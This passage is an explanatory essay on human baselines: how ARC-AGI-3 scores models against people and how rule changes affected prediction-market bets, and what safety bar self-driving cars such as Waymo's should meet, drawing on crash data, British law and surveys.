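If ten players are equally skilled and chance alone decides who does best on each level, each player has a 20% chance of finishing in the top two on any one level. The chance of doing so on all eight levels of a game is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Real players differ in skill, so someone who does well on one level is more likely to do well on the next, which raises the chance. In the extreme case, the same two players would finish in the top two on every level and both score 100%. But even a player with an independent 90% chance of finishing in the top two on each level would do so on all eight only 43%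 of the time.

A trader in *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, tried one of the games and used 469 actions over its eight levels, 19% fewer than the combined baseline of 577. The trader scored only 76.6%, because they used more actions than the baseline on a couple of levels and got no credit for using fewer on the others.

### Objections to the bar

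The main objection is that ARC Prize's slogan compares scores measured in different ways. People got 100% because at least one person could finish each game, while the models' scores depended on how efficiently they played. People would have scored much lower than 100% if they had been scored the same way as the models. *momom2's Shortform* estimates from ARC Prize's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

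The public results support this. Someone who finishes only the early levels of a game can't score more than those levels' share of the weight. If every level that people finished had earned full marks, the ten best attempts at each public game would have averaged about 72%. The average over all attempts can't be higher, and is probably much lower, because many people were slower than the baseline.

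Another objection concerns luck. A Manifold trader gave the example of a level where players must win a game of rock paper scissors against a machine. About half of ten players would win, so the second-best result would be a win. The human baseline would therefore be close to 100%, even though nobody can win more than half the time on average.

Critics also wanted models to have a harness. ARC Prize gave the models a short prompt, the grid as data and no tools. One trader complained that people could see the game while a model got "a massive json blob", a large block of data in text form.

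According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that general intelligence means the ability to handle a new task without special preparation. Ordinary people can play these games with no instructions, so a generally intelligent machine shouldn't need a person to write it a strategy. ARC Prize also had evidence that a harness can make a model look more general than it is. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a third kind of game the model scored 0% with or without it. The 97.1% score also suggests that the data format wasn't holding the model back.

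Chollet also defended the choice of participants, pointing out that many were unemployed or underemployed and that other benchmarks often use people with PhDs. This is a good answer to anyone who thought ARC Prize had tested an elite, but it doesn't answer the objection about the slogan. Hardly any ordinary person could match the second-best result from ten ordinary people on every level.

### The April change

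ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two scoring changes. The baseline on each level became the median player instead of the second-best, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115% of the baseline.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, however well they played afterwards. This is a milder version of the rock paper scissors problem, and a median helps because it is less sensitive to one lucky run. ARC Prize had also noticed players who beat the baseline easily on nearly every level and still scored less than 100% because of one bad level, as the Manifold trader had. A bonus for fast levels can now make up for a slow one.

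The new baseline is higher than "median" suggests because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who finished the level. If half of a large group finish, the median finisher is at the 75th percentile of the whole group. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two in the middle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* therefore sets the baseline at third place whether four or five people finish. The table applies this rule to a level that ten people set out to reach, and ranks anyone who didn't finish below everyone who did.

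| People who finish, out of ten | New baseline | Average percentile among all players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Second place | 82 |
| 4 or 5 | Third place | 73 |
| 6 or 7 | Fourth place | 64 |
| 8 or 9 | Fifth place | 55 |
| 10 | Sixth place | 45 |

The new baseline is the same as the old one on levels that only two or three people finish, such as the last level of five of the 25 public games. The change therefore lowered the bar most on the easy levels and often not at all on the hardest ones, which have the most weight.

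ARC Prize estimated that the two changes would raise both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. That is plausible for the models of April 2026, which scored less than 1%, but a strong player's score can rise much more. For example, if the second-best person finishes a level in 20 actions and the median finisher takes 30, an AI that takes 30 scores 100% on that level under the new rule, up from 44% under the old one.

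The higher maximum also affects scores. A player who easily beats the baseline on the first seven levels of an eight-level game but needs twice the baseline on the last would score 83% under the old rule, with the same baselines. ARC Prize's documents give two different scores under the new rule. Its methodology page limits a level's score to 115%, which gives 95% for the game. The formula in the technical report limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can earn 132% and the player gets the maximum of 100%. A bettor with a bar at 98% would need to know which limit ARC Prize uses.

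The published launch scores don't show the size of the effect. For the same moves, the new rules can't give a lower score than the old ones. But The Decoder reported 0.26% for GPT-5.4 at launch, and the revised technical report gives 0.20%. Something other than the scoring must have changed, perhaps the model's settings or the run itself.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the 55 semi-private games, the set ARC Prize uses for leading models. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear in the table.

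| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. It uses features that OpenAI designed for the model and includes no strategies for the games.

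At maximum effort the adapter added 36 points, which supports the critics who thought the bare test was holding models back. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, had already predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in developers' own systems, but it also said the official leaderboard would use no harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, labeled separately, so a bet on "the ARC-AGI-3 score" has to specify which one.

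In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that by this measure the model had "matched and surpassed human parity", though it doesn't consider Astra to be AGI. OpenAI's announcement put the 96% beside the 99.9%, but the 96% comes from a different run, which scored 98.6%.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while a participant in the human study cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

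Astra's best run would have scored at most 99.9% under the original March rules, because the new rules never give a lower score for the same moves. How far below 99.9% is hard to say, since ARC Prize does not publish the data on the private games, but the gap was probably small. Astra used about half as many actions as the median finisher, so on a typical level it would also have beaten the second-best person, unless that person used fewer than half the median number of actions. If Astra had needed 20% more actions than the second-best person on one level in ten, and had matched or beaten that person on the rest, it would have scored about 97% with equally weighted levels.

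The harness makes a much bigger difference. The launch test carried each of the model's replies forward to its next turn and gave it no other help. Today's Standard harness is the closest to that setup. Someone who bet in March based on the test conditions at the time could fairly argue that Astra's result is 62.7%, far below the human baseline under either scoring rule.

### How the markets coped

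Zvi Mowshowitz's market, where the trader reported scoring 76.6%, is on whether a model will score "at or above the human baseline" in 2026, with ARC Prize as the evaluator. After the April change, one trader sold 770 mana (Manifold's play money) of "no" shares. The trader still thought AI would probably fall short, but no longer wanted to hold a bet whose rules had changed. They sold partly because they believed an AI could now score up to 115%. Only the score for a single level can go that high. ARC Prize caps the score for each game at 100%, so the total can't exceed 100% either.

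Because of this limit, no model can meet the condition in the market's title, "above human scores", if the human baseline is 100%. A model needs full marks on every game just to equal that baseline. Before the change, another trader had argued that the market must use the technical report's definition, in which the human baseline is 100%. Under that definition, a score of 99.9% isn't enough, and all the "no" shares should pay out unless another model gets a perfect score by the end of the year.

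The case for "yes" is stronger, because the criteria leave the evaluation to the benchmark's creators. ARC Prize wrote that Astra "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency", which is what the benchmark measures. The technical report also defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching or exceeding human efficiency on average across the private games, which doesn't obviously require a perfect score. Someone who bought "no" because 100% looked unreachable would still have a reasonable complaint. The criteria should have specified whether the score or ARC Prize's verdict decides the outcome, and which harness counts.

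Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had a simpler bar, but its creator had less choice about the rules. The market relies on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. People had already traded on the original meaning when the scoring changed, so the creator was "pretty annoyed" and would have preferred to keep the old rules. But nobody outside ARC Prize could work out scores under the old rules, because the results on the private games aren't public, so the creator ruled that the new scores would count.

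Traders there had given a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before January 2027. Under the creator's ruling, Astra reached it in September, even in the Standard harness. It is less certain that Astra would have reached 50% under the old rules. The adapter score would almost certainly have stayed above 50%, but the Standard score was only 12.7 points above it.

In the third market, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the difficulty was how to treat harnesses. Its creator worried that an outside team could put a simple harness around an existing model and make that model's company the winner. The creator was inclined to count only a relatively plain language model, but admitted having argued the opposite in an earlier market. One trader replied that nobody could define a harness objectively. Another wanted to accept whatever ARC Prize put on its leaderboard.

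The worry was justified. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents presumably used the public games, which are easier and never count on ARC Prize's official leaderboard. The dispute probably didn't affect the bet's outcome. OpenAI's Astra passed 50% in both of ARC Prize's harnesses while Opus 5 was still at about 30%, so on those figures OpenAI passed 50% first under either interpretation.

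### Betting on somebody else's test

The new baseline is arguably a better measure than the old one, but it was unfair to people who had bet against AI. ARC Prize owes them nothing, since its job is to run a good benchmark. A panel of three outside academics reviews its testing policy, but ARC Prize says they don't check every result, and settling other people's bets isn't part of their role.

Keeping the games private made the problem worse. If all the games and results had been public, anyone could have recalculated Astra's score with the March baselines. But developers could then have trained their models on the games, and a high score would have meant much less. Bettors who want a test that models can't have memorised usually can't check the score themselves.

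An organiser can also change the conditions for winning a prize. In a Manifold market on the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-2, traders bet on whether ARC Prize would award any of its $1 million grand prize before 2027. The prize originally required a score of at least 85%. ARC Prize has since guaranteed that the best team will get the grand prize in 2026, because that is the ARC-AGI-2 competition's final year. A payment would therefore no longer prove that any system had reached 85%. This market's criteria allow for future changes to the test or threshold, but the criteria for the three ARC-AGI-3 markets did not when those markets opened.

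A bet on somebody else's benchmark could include a clause like this:

> This bet uses the score that [organiser] reports for [set of tasks] in [harness], under the rules in force on [date]. If the organiser changes the rules, [judge] recalculates the score under the old ones. If that is impossible, [the new score counts, or both sides get their money back]. A score of [number] or more counts as reaching the human baseline.

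Refunding both sides is the fairest choice if the change could plausibly decide the bet, but it gives the side that expects to lose a reason to welcome any change, however small. If the bar is 50%, accepting the new score is reasonable when the new rules would move a typical result by only a point or two. If the bar is exactly 100%, even a tiny change could decide the bet, so it would be better to set the bar slightly lower, at 98% for example, to avoid an argument over the last tenth of a point.

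## Average, attentive and careful drivers: the bar for self-driving cars

The choice of human baseline for self-driving cars affects road safety as well as the outcome of bets. Companies usually compare their cars with the average human driver. This is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes miles driven by people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone.

Suppose people drive 90% of their miles attentively, crashing once per million miles, and the other 10% impaired or distracted, crashing six times per million miles. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5 crashes per million miles. A car that is 20% safer than average crashes 1.2 times per million miles, which is 20% more often than an attentive driver. To match the attentive driver, it would have to be a third safer than average.

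In this invented example, a small share of risky driving causes 40% of all crashes, which raises the average crash rate. If the same tenth of drivers did all the risky driving, the other nine tenths really would be safer than average, and a car that only matched the average would be less safe than all of them.

### One collision, three bars

On 23 January 2026 a driverless car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue and hurried across the street through the gap between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the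 end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The board had not yet determined the cause.

The average driver is the lowest of three possible bars. We can't infer from an average rate what one driver would have done, but some drivers would have been looking at their phones and hit her at full speed. Compared with drivers as a whole, the Waymo almost certainly did well.

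Waymo also uses a stricter bar, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. According to Waymo's own figures in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, while the modeled driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph.

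The model's attentive driver is "in this same situation", which presumably means travelling at the same speed, so the comparison tests how quickly the car reacted and braked, not whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, argues for holding them to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, according to *Better Than Whom?* (2026) in the newsletter Changing Lanes. Such a driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared, because it was drop-off time, with children about, a crossing guard on duty and double-parked cars that could hide a child. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those conditions.

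The car might have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going slightly slower. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount, which on Waymo's figures was about 17² − 6², or 253. With equally hard braking over the same distance, the car would have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, it would have just stopped in time. This is a rough calculation from approximate speeds, and it assumes the girl would have run out the same distance ahead of the slower car.

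None of this proves that the Waymo was careless. It was already driving 8 mph below the speed limit, and Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to preliminary police information, the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. But the car could have braked better than an attentive driver would and still have approached less cautiously than a careful driver would. Quick reactions can offset a lack of caution in a crash rate, but the careful-driver standard requires both quick reactions and caution.

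The problem with the careful-driver standard is hindsight. After any crash, a critic can say that the car should have been going more slowly. Professional drivers pass schools at different speeds, and people don't normally blame the faster ones. Changing Lanes also raises the concern that companies would respond to such judgements by keeping their cars out of busy places. It proposes firm rules for settings that anyone can identify in advance, such as school zones at drop-off time, and an open investigation with no presumption of fault everywhere else. That seems a fair compromise, and the firm rules would cover the Santa Monica street, because the warning signs were visible before the girl ran out.

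### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make Britain's roads safer.

A car can meet one aim and miss the other. In the invented example, a car with a crash rate of 1.2 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would crash more often than an attentive driver, let alone a careful one. A car that matched careful drivers could make the roads slightly more dangerous if it mainly replaced professionals who were even safer.

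The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark already used to judge whether a person is driving safely. It is therefore the minimum the law expects of every driver, although many fall below it some of the time.

In their work leading to the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

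The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" the careful driver. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed the lower option, equivalence. It gave three main reasons:

- Careful drivers are already safer than the average, which includes impaired and distracted people.
- Nobody has defined a higher standard. When the department asked what one would look like, many of the behaviours people described also appeared in their descriptions of a careful driver.
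- A higher standard could add to the international requirements and delay the cars, along with any lives they would save.

The international requirements come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries use. Its regulation on automated driving calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The regulation was still a draft in June, and the department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

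Some people had asked for a numerical standard instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or being as safe as the safest few per cent of them. The department decided against this because Britain has no large fleet of self-driving cars, and small trials would take too long to give a statistically significant result. Collision rates also vary by type of road, police records are unreliable in some regions, and the result would be known only after the cars were in use.

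The draft statement therefore describes behaviour in ten principles, which include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking particular care around people such as children and cyclists. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard that is more precise and much easier to check than the words "careful and competent" alone.

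A behavioural test can be run before the car carries passengers, but it relies on the department's assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as they are. A machine could pass a long driving test and still make a rare mistake that no examiner thought to look for, because no person makes it. The Act deals with this partly by requiring the transport secretary to report every year on how the cars are performing.

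Under the draft, any comparison of crash figures should also use data that represents British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such data is hard to find, but in the example, using it would remove the risky tenth of miles and lower the human crash rate from 1.5 to 1.

Public opinion is roughly in line with the proposal. In six workshops held for the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. In the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, the department found a common complaint that comparing machines with human drivers, especially "average" ones, could lock in an unambitious standard.

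### The safety people ask for

In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online and found that most considered themselves safer than average. Most also said they would feel reasonably safe in a self-driving car, buy one or allow them on public roads only if the cars drove more safely than they themselves did.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) measured both beliefs in three studies with 4,566 people in total. In each study, they asked some people about riding in a self-driving car and others about riding with a human driver.

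| People | How they rated their own driving | What they wanted from a driver or car |
|---|---|---|
| 1,745, representative US sample | Median: 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them | Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average |
| 896, representative US sample | Median: safer than 76% of US drivers | More safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels |
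| 1,925 online workers | Mean: safer than 73% of drivers, or 61% after reading about overconfidence | Mean: safer than 79% of drivers for a self-driving car, 68% for a human |

The first result doesn't necessarily show overconfidence. In the example at the start of this section, an attentive driver could truthfully say that a third of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. For 66% to disappear, though, the risky tenth of miles would have to be about 20 times as dangerous as the rest. The first study also gave people no way to rate themselves below average. The second study avoided both problems by asking for a percentile. People could place themselves in the bottom half, and only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. Most people still put themselves in roughly the top quarter.

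The second study is also flawed, because its question about self-driving cars explained safety with examples of a lower risk of death but asked for an answer as a percentile of drivers. A car with 50% less risk than average is very different from one safer than 50% of drivers, and some people probably confused the two.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by telling half the participants that people tend to overrate their own driving. These participants rated themselves 12 percentiles lower and became more willing to ride with an ordinary human driver, but they demanded about as much from a self-driving car as before. So overconfidence can't fully explain why people want self-driving cars to be so safe. Some people also trust a machine less than an equally safe person.

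These surveys are better evidence about whether people will buy a ride than about where the law should set the bar, because passengers' belief that they are excellent drivers doesn't change how safe an attentive driver is. The answers were also about hypothetical cars, and Shariff and colleagues accept that people may behave differently once they can hail a real one.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest case for a low bar is that people die while developers work on a better car. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which compared allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. In the study, allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for nearly perfect cars. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and driving in real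 traffic would help developers improve them faster.

That estimate depends on people using the cars. If only 11% are willing to ride in a car that is 10% safer than average, most of the early benefit disappears. Early crashes could also put people off for years, in which case a low bar, meant to bring safer cars sooner, would delay them.

A self-driving car's effect on safety also depends on which drivers it replaces. In the invented example, a car 10% safer than average has 1.35 crashes per million miles. Replacing a drunk or distracted driver with this car cuts the crash risk per mile by more than three quarters, but replacing an attentive driver raises it by 35%. Overall, the car prevents crashes if drunk or distracted drivers would have driven more than 7% of the miles it takes over. A robotaxi picking up passengers outside a bar at midnight would easily meet that condition, but one taking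 sober commuters to work might not.

Changing Lanes considers the harm caused by delay the hardest objection to a high bar, but points out that this objection would justify any car that beat the average, however badly it drove around children. A careful car would replace drunk drivers too, but that doesn't remove the harm of delay, because the careful car may arrive years later.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, contrasts two arguments based on drug trials. A neurosurgeon writing in *The New York Times* compares self-driving cars to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early and give it to everybody. More than 39,000 Americans died in road crashes in a year. A writer of a book on automated driving argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths and injuries. Several of Schneier's readers answered that researchers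 stop a trial when more people die with the treatment than without it, not whenever somebody dies. They are right about trials, but patients in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike a child crossing the street near a self-driving car.

### How many miles it takes to prove

People rarely cause fatal crashes in proportion to how much they drive, as Vance's reliability estimates also suggested, so a fleet has to drive a very long way to prove that it causes fewer. Suppose its cars kill people at the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that they drive *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The number of miles is therefore

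*n* = ln 20 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

If a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, that would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the US average. A single death would considerably increase the number of miles needed.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate below the US average, with no deaths so far | 275 million |
| The same, with one death so far | 435 million |
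| Death rate below half the US average, with no deaths so far | 550 million |
| Death rate below the US average, if it is really 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | About 13 billion |

*Driving to safety*, a 2016 RAND paper whose abstract Schneier reproduces, concluded that such proof could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets at the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so regulators who demanded the proof before release would in effect be banning the cars.

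Injury rates can be compared much sooner. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need less than a million miles without an injury crash to show that it was better than human drivers.

In a book excerpt on Safe Autonomy, Koopman instead argues that this uncertainty is a reason for developers to aim for cars at least ten times safer than human drivers, and perhaps a hundred times. He treats the hundred as a design target and doesn't expect anyone to prove it. If developers aim for a hundred and their estimate is ten times too optimistic, the cars will still be ten times safer than human drivers. Koopman notes that engineers in other fields often use a safety factor of only two where they understand the problem well. The larger margin makes sense when a company has to predict a new car's safety, but it is less necessary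 once the car has a long record.

### Waymo's record

Waymo now has such a record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
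| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is not luck.

Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's lead would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

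The comparison has two larger limits. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles, and Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. The total is just short of the 275 million miles in the calculation above, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and the national average includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no record.

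The human baseline includes all drivers, drunk or sober. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of attentive drivers, but nobody can calculate their rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Waymo's lead is still probably too big to be due only to bad drivers in the baseline. If, for example, a tenth of miles were six times as dangerous as the rest, a car with 82% fewer crashes than average would have 73% fewer than an attentive driver. For the attentive driver to match Waymo, those risky miles would have to be about 47 times as dangerous as the rest. Waymo's cars therefore very probably have fewer injury crashes than attentive people do on the same streets.

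An independent study also found fewer crashes, but by a smaller margin. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 68% figure counts only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Researchers had to judge this from each crash report, so they may have misclassified some, and only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified.

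The results varied widely between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), which considers the human baseline far too low, suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

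Crash rates also don't count dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. The NTSB is investigating incidents in which Waymo cars failed to stop properly for school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but the NTSB's investigation includes incidents from January 2026. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Regulators use such queries to check whether a recall has worked.

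A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so it can keep an excellent crash record while breaking a rule that every careful driver knows. Under Britain's draft principles, the violation would count against it immediately. On this evidence, Waymo easily clears the average-driver bar for injuries and very probably the attentive-driver bar too, but it is still unclear whether its cars are careful in the British sense.

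### Bets on self-driving cars

Well-known bets on self-driving cars have mostly been about availability rather than safety. In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood that fully autonomous cars would be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later bet on the mathematical olympiad, made about a dozen even-odds bets that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023.

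| Bet | Must the car be safer than people? | Where must it drive? | Who must be able to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack and Atwood | No | Anywhere a person reasonably could | Paying passengers in at least one of the ten largest US metropolitan areas |
| Christiano's usual terms | No | Ten US cities | The public |
| Christiano's stricter terms | No | Enough of each city, in enough weather, to cover more than half of its commutes | The public |

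Carmack and Atwood's bet depends mainly on where and in what conditions a car can drive itself. It requires "Level 5", the top of an industry scale, which means a car that can drive in all conditions without human input. According to IIHS, Level 5 cars do not yet exist. Waymo's cars are Level 4, because they drive themselves only within a limited area and under certain conditions. They won't win the bet for Carmack at that level, no matter how few people they injure.

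The wording is awkward because a car that can drive anywhere doesn't need a list of cities. Some readers suggested that the bettors meant a car that could go anywhere within a major city. Atwood later explained that one large metropolitan area would be enough, that the car could refuse to drive in an emergency such as a hurricane, and that help from a remote operator would count as human intervention. This last condition would be another obstacle for Waymo, since a remote agent in Michigan gave its car directions for moving to the kerb after the Santa Monica collision. If the bet had required only paid driverless rides in one of the ten largest areas, Carmack would have won years early.

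Paul Christiano's bets depended on commercial availability, and he lost them. In a review of the bets, Christiano (2023) counts Phoenix in 2022 as the first city that might have qualified. One reader listed eight cities where the company Cruise was running or planning a service. Others objected that San Francisco had a waiting list and that Cruise served many users there in only half the city, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The disagreement didn't change the result, because even the generous count fell short of the required ten cities.

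About three years afterwards, Christiano reported that Waymo's website listed 11 US cities, but he thought at least a few still had waiting lists. Those waiting lists could have decided a bet with a later deadline, because a bettor who counted every listed city would have said the bar had been met, while one who required open access could have disagreed. The stricter terms avoid part of this dispute by measuring how many commutes the service covers, but somebody would have to collect data on commuters and the weather in each city.

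Christiano also estimated that Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco. That is a guess about one city, but it suggests that the reluctance people express in surveys hasn't stopped them from riding in the cars.

Safety affects these bets only indirectly. A company whose cars crash constantly is unlikely to keep its permits, but one with very safe cars could still expand slowly because of cost, local politics or a pandemic. Christiano thinks the pandemic was a major setback for ride-hailing. Losing such a bet is therefore weak evidence that the cars drove worse than people.

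A bet on safety would have to specify which human drivers to compare against and which type of crash to count. It could require a self-driving fleet to have at least 75% fewer injury crashes per mile than all human drivers on the same roads, over 100 million miles, with the bettors using IIHS's analysis to settle the result. The margin is large because the available data include bad drivers. Bettors who also care about caution around schools need a separate condition, such as no confirmed failures to stop for a school bus in the final year.
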